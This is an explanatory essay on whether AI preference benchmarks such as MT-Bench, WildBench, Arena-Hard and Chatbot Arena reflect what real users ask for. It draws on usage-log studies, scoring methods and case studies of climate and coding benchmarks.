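# Judging whether preference benchmarks represent what users ask of AI models

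## What preference benchmarks measure and what it means to be representative

A preference benchmark scores AI models by which of their answers people prefer, or by the verdicts of a judge model, a language model that stands in for those people. Researchers adopted the method because most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a travel post or a letter of complaint, has no single correct answer, so a program cannot mark it as it would a multiple-choice exam.

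People usually look up a model's rank to find out which model will be most useful for their own requests. They can rely on the rank for this only if the benchmark is representative, meaning that its requests, judges and setting resemble those of the users in question. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the benchmark's makers built it.

All preference benchmarks are built in the same basic way. Somebody assembles a set of requests, often called prompts, and two or more models answer each one. An annotator (a person who judges model answers) or a judge model then picks the better answer or grades each one. A scoring rule combines thousands of these judgments into one number per model.

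### Where the requests come from

The simplest way to get requests is to write them, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did for MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay. In one, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared two answers to each question and picked the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, so the researchers ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

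"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also compared GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench's 80 questions with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could replace those 58 people on those 80 questions, but it doesn't show that the questions resemble what users ask. The questions are split evenly, with ten in each of eight categories, which suggests that the mix wasn't based on a count of real requests.

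A second approach is to select requests from usage logs, which are records of real conversations between users and a deployed model. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) started from a million conversations in WildChat, a public collection. The researchers removed very short or long requests, conversations of more than five turns, anything not in English, toxic content and near-duplicates. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest, keeping the shares of the categories close to the original, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. WildBench therefore has roughly the same mix of categories as the original log, but a smaller share of easy requests. Its requests average 978 characters, compared with 202 in MT-Bench. A judge model compares answers using a checklist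 of five to ten questions written for each task.

Arena-Hard, from the same year, filters prompts more strictly. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 200,000 prompts from the website Chatbot Arena, discarded multi-turn conversations and non-English text, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, including specificity, complexity and domain knowledge. The researchers then removed prompts with fewer than six points and whole topics with a low average score. The benchmark uses two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, 500 in total. A judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, seeing the pair in both orders. Testing a model this way costs about $20.

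The website itself uses the third design, which has no fixed set of requests. Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The site received 4,700 votes in its first week. At the renaming, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month.

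Published claims differ on how well Arena's visitors represent users in general. In its launch post of May 2023, Arena said only that its votes represented "some use cases" of language models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) went further in the introduction to *Chatbot Arena*, describing the prompts as an accurate reflection of real-world applications. In the limitations section, however, they expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that a chat website may not reflect use in production or in specialised fields. The limitations section is the better guide, since the paper does not compare Arena's users with users elsewhere.

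### From votes to a score

Arena, Arena-Hard and many other benchmarks compute their scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per contestant. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the model gives the probability that A's answer wins as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of the comparisons between them. A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64%, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. A model that leads by 400 points should win ten out of eleven.

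A computer finds the ratings by searching for the numbers that make the recorded results most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding the same amount to every model's rating leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The 400 in the formula and the typical values above 1,000 imitate chess ratings, and LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes this scale as purely cosmetic.

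In its first months the site used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, explains why the site switched to Bradley–Terry that December. Chess players improve or decline, but most models stay fixed after release, and the site had every past vote on file, so it could ignore the order of the votes. A tie counted as half a win and half a loss. Press reports still use the name "Elo".

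Leads at the top of the table are now small. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4 for the week to 6 September 2026. Under the formula, a two-point lead is a win rate of 50.3%. All of the top ten scored above 1492, and even a 15-point lead means winning only 52 comparisons in 100. Someone choosing between these models for a particular job learns very little from their order.

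The more serious limitation is that the formula has no term for the request or the voter, so a rating averages over whatever people happened to ask and whoever happened to vote. Chiang and colleagues took thirty prompts from each of several topics on the site and had a judge model compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. On a benchmark with nine film requests for every game request, GPT-4 would win about 58% of comparisons, a rating lead of roughly 50 points. With the same models and answers but the proportions reversed, it would win about 92%, a lead of roughly 430 points. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the gap between the two topics is wide enough that it is unlikely to be noise.

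LMSYS had the same problem with its own data. In December 2023 the March version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, but the two had collected most of their votes in different periods. The possible explanations LMSYS listed included that people preferred the older version and that the site's users, or the things they asked, had changed between those periods. The older version kept its standing after about 1,000 new votes, which favours the first explanation, but the ratings alone could not have shown which was right.

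### Requests, people and conditions of use

The suspicion that tests don't reflect what users ask is older than any of these benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and clear statement of it. The paper describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that learned from human judgements of its answers. Contractors sorted the prompts that customers sent to the company's models. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, while only about 18% were classification or question answering, which public language datasets favour because a program can score them.

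To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of two large compilations of public datasets, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. They then asked contractors to compare the resulting models with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%.

This comparison is not quite fair, because InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning on the contractors' own preferences. The same paper has a better comparison, against a GPT-3 baseline that had only imitated answers written by the contractors. A minority of those answers were to customers' prompts. The contractors had made up the rest of the prompts, some of them to match uses that customers had named when they applied for access. The FLAN and T0 versions won just 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons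 against this baseline. Here the training method is much the same and the main difference is the data. About 13,000 examples written by hand served these customers better than a million from public datasets, though some of the advantage may come from the contractors' style of answering, since the same team wrote the examples and judged the results.

Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged whom their test left out, and their caveats separate three things that people tend to conflate when they call a benchmark representative.

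OpenAI's customers had come off a waiting list that began with the company's own employees, so even a perfect sample of the customers' prompts would have represented an unusual group. User demand is the distribution of requests that a stated group of users makes of a stated product in a stated period, so no one can check a benchmark against it until the group is named.

Benchmarks also differ in who judges the answers. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, rated answers to prompts that other people had written, and had to guess what the writer wanted. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Arena avoids this guessing because visitors vote on answers to their own requests, but they may not judge them carefully. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of votes and check facts with a search engine, the students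 agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time and with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. The researchers attributed most of that gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The conditions in which people judge answers can also differ from those in which they use them. OpenAI's contractors could not see how an answer would be used, and the prompts came from a web page for trying out models, not from the products that customers had built. Arena users likewise vote soon after reading an answer, usually before running the code or sending the letter they asked for.

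A benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 requests from users of K-Dense Web, an online AI agent for scientists. It used each user's first message word for word and any attached files, which 70% of the requests had. It would be hard to get more realistic opening requests for these users. But three judge models did the scoring, not scientists, and the researchers discarded every later message in the conversation. The tested models also ran without the databases and scientific tools that the real product supplies. A K-Dense customer can learn something from the results about how models handle requests like theirs, but rather less about how satisfied they would be with the product.

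### Two kinds of validity, and two kinds of unrealistic task

Brueckner and colleagues describe the gap between easily scored tests and real requests as a problem of construct validity. The term comes from psychological testing and means the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Preference benchmarks are usually meant to measure helpfulness, but other qualities can affect the score. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They padded each answer with a reworded copy of its list, which added no information. Two of the judge models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, rated the padded version better 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. A benchmark that used GPT-3.5 or Claude-v1 as its judge would therefore have partly measured length.

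Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome outside the test, such as whether users finish their work faster with the higher-ranked model. Benchmark papers often report weaker evidence, a correlation with another benchmark. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between WildBench scores and Arena ratings for top-ranking models, and Li and colleagues report 98.6% for Arena-Hard. Arena is itself a preference benchmark, so these correlations show that a cheaper test can reproduce its results, including whatever Arena gets wrong about users. Circularity is also a risk, since judge models may reward the habits of their own writing, as Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*.

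In the Arena-Hard paper, Li and colleagues drew two sets of 250 requests from WildChat, one through their quality filter and one at random, and had GPT-4-Turbo judge both. The ranking from the filtered set had a 91.5% correlation with Arena's ranking, compared with 45.5% for the random set. Noise is not an obvious explanation, because the random set still separated 75.6% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 86.7% for the filtered set. It apparently ranked many models clearly, but in a different order from Arena's. Li and colleagues present the gap in correlation as evidence that their filter works. It could also mean that different models do better on ordinary, unfiltered requests, or that the judge model falls back on style when a request is easy. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to serve ordinary users.

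The filter changes the requests in two ways that are easy to confuse. An idealised task is more complete, self-contained and clearly worded than real requests, and it is finished in one turn. One MT-Bench task, for example, is to find f(2) given f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. Plenty of users want help with homework like this, but a real pupil may well send a photo of half a worksheet and the words "i keep getting this wrong". An unusual scenario is a task that someone chose because it is rare, hard or likely to provoke failure, not because users often bring it. One example is a request to rewrite a blog post so that every sentence starts with A. The request is naturally worded, but few people will ever need it.

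Some of Arena-Hard's seven qualities favour idealised tasks, and others favour difficult ones. Prompts earn a point for specificity if they leave no ambiguity, and further points for complexity and domain knowledge. Game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while flirty texting was among the low-scoring topics even though visitors to the site had asked about it.

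## Defining the users and measuring what they ask for

To judge whether a test task is unusual, we need to know what users usually ask for, and published counts disagree. In one large study of ChatGPT, programming made up about 4% of messages. In a study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, computing tasks made up 35% of conversations. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that benchmark makers also face: whose requests to count, on which product, over what period and in what unit.

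### Users, product and period

The makers of a benchmark should be able to say which users its score is for, as specifically as "adults using personal ChatGPT accounts in September 2026". "People who use chatbots" is too vague, because even one company's model attracts different requests through different products. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up 36% of use on the Claude.ai website in an earlier period, but 44% of traffic through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. Requests also vary by country. Anthropic found that people in countries where few use Claude tend to use it more for coding, while people in countries with many users bring it a wider range of tasks.

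What users ask for also varies with the day of the week and the time of year. In the newest Anthropic Economic Index report on how people use Claude, which covers spring 2026, Anthropic found that personal requests rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

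The mix of uses can shift over longer periods. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use during the period studied, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. By the end of that period, a benchmark that copied the earlier mix would have given writing one and a half times its actual share of use.

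### What to count

After choosing the users and period, a benchmark's makers must decide whether to count conversations or messages. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, the public log that supplied WildBench's tasks. Translation was the most common kind of request, at 9.1% of conversations, while tutoring made up 5.9%. But translations averaged 1.35 turns, a turn being one user message and its reply, and tutoring averaged 3.13. Every 100 conversations therefore included about 12 turns of translation and 18 of tutoring, so tutoring is more typical by number of messages even though translation appears in more conversations.

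Counting messages also favours products in which people go back and forth. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained one human prompt. Counting messages would give the chat 13 times the weight for the same kind of output.

Counting users instead of conversations gives more weight to people who rarely use a chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Programming made up 5.1% of conversations for people active on ten days or fewer and 8.9% for people active on at least 26 days. For travel, the shares were 3.2% and 1.2%. Most users were in the first group, but those in the second held many more conversations each.

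Weighting conversations by money, hours or potential harm takes more guesswork, because logs don't record these. Anthropic estimates a task's value from the wages of US workers who do that kind of work, and it also estimates how long a person would need without AI. Weighting by wages can give very different results from weighting by computation. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, so a conversation about pharmacists' work counts as much as nearly three about statistical assistants' work when weighted by wages. But the pharmacists' conversation uses only about a twentieth as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as one about statistical assistants' work. A question about a drug dose might outweigh hundreds of others if weighted by potential harm, but someone would have to estimate the effects of a wrong answer.

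Any choice of unit favors some users or uses over others. For a public ranking that millions of ordinary people consult, counting each user equally seems the most defensible, since otherwise the heaviest users' requests determine what counts as typical. A company paying for its employees' subscriptions has better reason to count hours or wages.

### Measuring demand from usage logs

A company can learn what its users ask for from its logs, but its staff shouldn't read millions of private conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort the messages into categories instead. Software removed identifying details first, and no researcher saw what anyone had written. The team came from OpenAI's economic research group and included the Harvard economist David Deming. The HBS AI Institute gives the sample as about 1.1 million conversations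 from May 2024 to June 2025, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million for the whole analysis.

OpenAI now publishes regular figures of this kind under the name Signals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the process for data up to December 2025:

1. OpenAI draws 100,000 messages at random from each month.
2. A language model strips out identifying details, and the system detaches each message from the user's account.
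3. Another model, gpt-5-mini, reads the message with up to ten earlier ones for context and gives it a single label. There are 24 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics.
4. OpenAI adds a small amount of random noise to the totals, so that nobody can use them to work out what a particular message contained.

With 100,000 messages, chance alone would move a share of 28% by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, so labelling is a bigger worry. OpenAI's instructions to the classifier list "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which belongs to the topic of practical guidance. They list "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of a request for specific information, which belongs to information seeking. Reasonable people could swap the two. Moving the line between the topics would change the size of both, even if users' requests stayed the same.

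The usual safeguard is to compare the model's labels with human labels. OpenAI couldn't do this on its own users' messages without reading them, so it used conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that the 2025 study checked only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with one another. The check also covered a different set of users, who may phrase things differently from ChatGPT's users.

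Logs show fairly well what people ask about, but they are a poor guide to whether people got it, because labels for task completion are much less reliable. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Hicke and Tomlinson adapted prompts from an earlier study in which a model's labels had agreed with human consensus at 0.57 for the user's purpose and 0.70 for the subject. When they asked two people whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, their agreement was only 0.25.

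The sampling rule also matters. The 2025 study sampled conversations and took one message from each, whereas Signals samples messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI says this change altered some of the shares. The study put non-work use above 70% by mid-2025, but the Signals figures cited by Ma and colleagues put it at 62.7%. Some of that gap may come from comparing different months.

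### Why ChatGPT, Claude and Agent Mode look so different

Three topics account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations in the 2025 study. *What ChatGPT Users Want* lists them as practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and information seeking (21.3%). Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages.

Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February 2026 and matched them to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. On Claude.ai, 35% of conversations matched tasks from computing and mathematical occupations. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week of Agent Mode, a part of its website where models can run commands, search the web and write files. It classed 17.5% of them as writing code, 8.9% as debugging code, 10.8% as research and lookup, 10.6% as planning and brainstorming, and 10.2% as image or video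 work.

| Source | Product | Unit | What counts as coding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT, personal use | Messages | Programming as the topic | About 4% |
| Anthropic | Claude.ai | Conversations | Any task from a computing or mathematical occupation | 35% |
| Arena | Agent Mode | Tasks, sometimes several per session | Writing or debugging code | 26.4% |

Anthropic's definition is the broadest, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. ChatGPT's technical help category includes calculation and data analysis as well as programming, yet it came to a little under 9% in the Signals figures that Ma and colleagues used.

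Differences in users and tools probably explain more. Anthropic says Claude's early adopters were highly technical, while ChatGPT had reached around 10% of the world's adults by July 2025. Agent Mode attracts people who have tasks for an agent. The model ran shell commands in 41.1% of its sessions, which a simple request such as writing a birthday message wouldn't require. Coding is even more common in sessions with very long chains of tool use, 53.2% of which Arena classed as coding or repairing a code base.

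In spring 2026, code and technical work made up about a sixth of the outputs from Claude's chat and from Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. This share is not directly comparable with February's 35%, because the new measure classifies what the model produced, and a conversation about a software fault may well end in an explanation rather than code. By occupation, computing still accounted for roughly 30% of Claude use.

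These differences are large enough to change a benchmark's results. In Chiang and colleagues' small comparison, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat far more often on Python games than on film recommendations. Suppose, crudely, that GPT-4's win rate on Python games held for all coding and its win rate on film recommendations held for everything else. GPT-4 would then win 55% of comparisons if coding had the same share of prompts as on ChatGPT, and 68% if it had the same share as on Claude.ai. Its lead on the Arena scale would grow from about 35 points to about 135 without any change in either model.

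### Requests that the logs miss

OpenAI leaves out of its figures people who opted out of having their messages used for training, people who say they are under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Each exclusion has a good reason, but the exclusions probably distort the mix of requests. Without under-18s, the figures must miss a lot of homework. People also have most reason to delete conversations about illness, debt or divorce, where a bad answer could do real damage.

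Business use is a larger gap. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only personal plans, leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that such figures understate use at work and in education, and says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. A falling share of coding in a chat log may therefore mean only that programmers have switched to a coding agent. Anthropic could look for such a shift in data from both its chatbot and its API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API.

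Researchers can exclude many users' requests if they filter by language when turning logs into benchmarks. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). But WildBench and Arena-Hard both excluded everything that wasn't in English.

Broad categories can hide local needs even when a log includes the right people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as the ChatGPT study, examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Deriving topics from the data revealed uses such as religion and earning money online, which a fixed list had placed under generic headings. People who donate their chat histories are unusual, so the exact proportions may not hold for other users in those countries.

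The hardest requests to count are those that people don't make because models used to fail at them. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing and finding media rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026. The share had been climbing all year, so the release may not explain the whole increase, but many of those users presumably wanted pictures before a model could make good ones. A benchmark built from an older log would have given images too little weight just as they became useful.

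People may rarely ask AI for help with management because they assume it can't do it. In a survey that Anthropic linked to Claude use, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents named judgement and management as things that AI can't do. If AI can do these things, or soon will, the logs will be slow to reflect it, because people rarely revisit old assumptions. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users pursued 10–30% fewer kinds of task and subject late in their history than at the start.

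OpenAI's figures show that within six months, users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. That number is a running total, which can only go up, so it can grow even if users settle into a few habits and only occasionally try something new. To find out what people need but don't ask for, researchers would have to interview them about their work, including people who gave up on chatbots or never used them.

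### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, so they rely on public ones. To build one such dataset, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

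LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size as WildChat, with a million conversations from some 210,000 users. LMSYS collected them in 2023 from people trying out models on its chat website. Some of these people were probably testing the models and didn't need the answers. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M were in English, compared with 53% in WildChat. WildChat's user messages were also about four times as long, averaging 296 tokens compared with 70.

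Zhao and colleagues warned that most WildChat users probably worked in or around IT, and that anonymity may have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic. Free access to GPT-4 may also have attracted enthusiasts. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot and found that even WildChat's light users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, while the figures for Copilot's light users were 5.1% and 3.5%. WildChat's overall mix of conversations was closer to that of Copilot's heaviest users, but still not very close.

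Ma and colleagues' Australian study used the same topic labels as OpenAI, which allows a second comparison. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of the WildChat conversations, against 28.8% in Signals. Work made up 61.1%, against 37.3%, but part of that gap may come from different definitions. Ma and colleagues describe work as including academic activity, while OpenAI's classifier identifies work or employment. They present the comparison as descriptive because the two samples differ in country, period and users.

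Both logs are also dated. About three-quarters of the conversations in the original WildChat were with GPT-3.5, so they show what people thought worth asking a model that is now several generations old. Users typed into a plain text box, so the logs contain little trace of the images and files that people now attach.

Newer data doesn't necessarily solve this. An extended version of WildChat runs to July 2025 and holds 4.8 million conversations, but Hicke and Tomlinson found huge bursts of prompts built from identical templates in its later months, apparently sent by software using the free chatbot as an API, so they dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. Ma and colleagues kept those months, and reported that self-expression, which includes small talk and personal reflection, rose from under 10% of Australian conversations in most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. They suggest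 that people were becoming more comfortable confiding in the chatbot. But the rise happened entirely in the months that Hicke and Tomlinson dropped, so automated traffic could explain some of it.

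## Comparing a benchmark's tasks with user demand

To find out whether a benchmark resembles user demand, researchers sort its tasks and a sample of real requests into the same categories and compare the share in each category. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the categories and assigning the labels.

### Labelling both sides

Topic alone is too coarse for this comparison. "How long does a landlord have to fix the heating?" and "write to my landlord about the heating" have the same topic, but one person wants a fact and the other wants a finished letter. A useful comparison labels each request with at least its topic, the user's intent, and the expected form of the answer, such as a single figure, a list or several paragraphs.

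Researchers should draw the categories from both the benchmark tasks and the user requests. If they use the benchmark alone, many real requests will end up under "other", which hides their differences. The same person or model should then label both sets under the same instructions, ideally without knowing which set an item came from, and people should check a sample of the labels. The units should also match. Researchers can compare single-turn tasks with the opening messages of conversations, since later messages often depend on earlier ones.

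### Two measures and their blind spots

Suppose 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are requests for a fact, 10 are for advice and 10 are for a piece of writing. Among users' requests, 30% are for a fact, 30% for advice and 40% for a piece of writing.

| Category | Benchmark share | Demand share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| Advice | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Writing | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

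The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

½ × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5

Half of the benchmark's tasks would have to change category to match demand. Its makers could replace 50 fact lookups with 20 requests for advice and 30 for writing. The distance is 0 when the benchmark and user demand have the same share of each category, and 1 when they have no category in common.

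Cosine similarity treats each list of shares as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows line up, from 0 for no shared category to 1 for identical shares:

(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (√0.66 × √0.34) ≈ 0.65

The numbers under the square roots are the sums of the squared shares on each side. A similarity of 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of the tasks match, and it has no other simple interpretation. The measure also gives large categories most of the influence. If demand were 80% facts, 10% advice and 10% writing, a benchmark with 80% facts, 20% advice and no writing would still score 0.985.

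Total variation is easier to interpret, but it treats every change of category as equally serious. Replacing a Python task with a JavaScript task counts as much as replacing it with a poem. The result also depends on how broad the categories are. If we merge facts and advice into "information" in the example above, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although no task has changed. Small benchmarks also look somewhat unrepresentative by chance. If we drew 80 tasks at random from ten equally common kinds of request, their distance from the full population would typically be about 0.13.

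Both measures can miss mismatched combinations when researchers compare topic and intent separately. If half of users want facts about health and half want advice about coding, a benchmark split evenly between health advice and coding facts would match perfectly on both topic and intent, yet contain none of the kinds of tasks users bring. For these reasons, the full list of differences is worth publishing beside any summary number.

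Some differences don't show up in broad categories. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared machine-written questions about a collection of documents with questions gathered from users in a survey. The machine-written questions were spread across the whole collection, while users mostly asked about a few things, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the users' questions and 0.233 on the machine-written ones. The order of requests can matter too, so *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) also compares session length and how often one kind of task follows another.

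Researchers can also compare texts directly, without categories, by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) did this for two safety benchmarks and 9,089 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The average similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and 0.055 between them and the users' requests. This method avoids arguments about category boundaries, but readers can't tell from an average which requests are missing from the benchmarks.

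### Climate questions

In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) applied the full procedure to climate change. They collected 1,706 user requests from WildChat, 1,331 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 3,033 that members of the French public had sent to ClimateQ&A, a chatbot built for climate questions. They used a language model to find the climate conversations in the two general logs, and kept only each user's first message.

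The benchmark in this comparison is ClimaQA, which has 540 questions checked by experts and 2,543 synthetic ones. Language models generated both sets from textbooks. ClimaQA marks answers as right or wrong, so it is not a preference benchmark, but its tasks can be compared with user demand in the same way.

A model suggested up to three topics for each text, producing 10,730. Models then merged near-duplicates over several rounds, and the researchers settled on 25 by hand. They also drew up 29 intents and 29 answer forms, plus "other" categories for each. GPT-5-mini gave each question up to three labels of each type, listing the most relevant first.

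The researchers weighted these labels by rank. Every question has the same total weight, split among its K labels in the ratio K : (K−1) : … : 1, so the first of three labels gets a half, the second a third and the last a sixth. The ratio is arbitrary, but the conclusions stayed broadly the same when the researchers weighted the labels equally.

The three user sources had very similar topics, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, but ClimaQA's were quite different. The share of atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in ClimaQA than among users, so at least that much of the benchmark's weight would have to move to other topics to match what users asked. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which ClimaQA barely covered.

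Fact lookup made up as much as 60% of ClimaQA, around 40 percentage points more than its share of user requests. Users more often wanted advice or help with practical writing. They also tended to need answers in paragraphs and lists, while ClimaQA mostly required single values, brief statements and multiple-choice answers. Liu and colleagues compared only questions on atmospheric science to check whether ClimaQA's narrow topic fully explained these differences, and the gaps in intent and form remained.

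This is strong evidence that ClimaQA doesn't represent what the public asks chatbots about climate change. It is much weaker evidence about climate benchmarks in general, because both sets of test questions come from the same family. ClimaQA describes itself as a test of graduate-level climate science, so it is unsurprising that its questions differ from the public's. The mismatch is a problem when someone uses the scores to choose a chatbot for a general audience.

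The user data also has weaknesses. ClimateQ&A supplied half of the questions, and people used it differently from a general chatbot. About 24% of its questions were fact lookups, a markedly higher share than in the other sources, while the two general logs had more requests for writing. The similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 applies only to topics. The public logs also contain requests that look like test material. One of the WildChat examples in the paper is a multiple-choice question about water management, with options A to D.

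Models made most of the labels, and the human check was small. Six people labelled 150 texts from all eleven of the project's datasets, including only 45 questions from users to chatbots and 30 texts from ClimaQA. The overlap between the model's labels and theirs averaged 0.71 for topic, 0.74 for intent and 0.78 for form, where 1 means identical sets of labels. The check used broad headings, although the main findings concern finer categories. Errors of this size could easily shift a share by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to have produced a gap of 63 points.

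The researchers suggest writing better tests from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, whose topics had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.88 with people's questions. That would probably fix much of the imbalance in topics. But a paragraph in a report has no user intent or expected answer form, so the researchers had to label both as "other". Anyone writing questions from the reports could still end up with thousands of fact lookups. Posts on Reddit's climate forums may help more, since they are questions. Their topics had a similarity of at least 0.85 with each of the chatbot sources, though forum users asked for explanations of causes more often than users of general chatbots.

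### Coding tasks

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for coding agents in *Trace2Eval*. They sampled about 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. They compared these with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models resolve reported issues in existing software. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of SWE-bench but 13.8% of the real sessions.

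The 13.8% excludes nearly half of the coding sessions because they had no label for the type of task. Even if every unlabelled session had been a bug fix, the share would rise to only 55%, so a gap would remain.

The published distances are less robust. Shi and colleagues give a total variation distance of 0.72 for broad task type, but they appear to count "no label" as a category. SWE-bench has no tasks in that category, so every unlabelled session makes it look less representative. Without the unlabelled sessions, the distance is 0.47, because programming accounted for all of SWE-bench and 53.1% of the labelled sessions. That is still large, but about a third smaller than the published figure.

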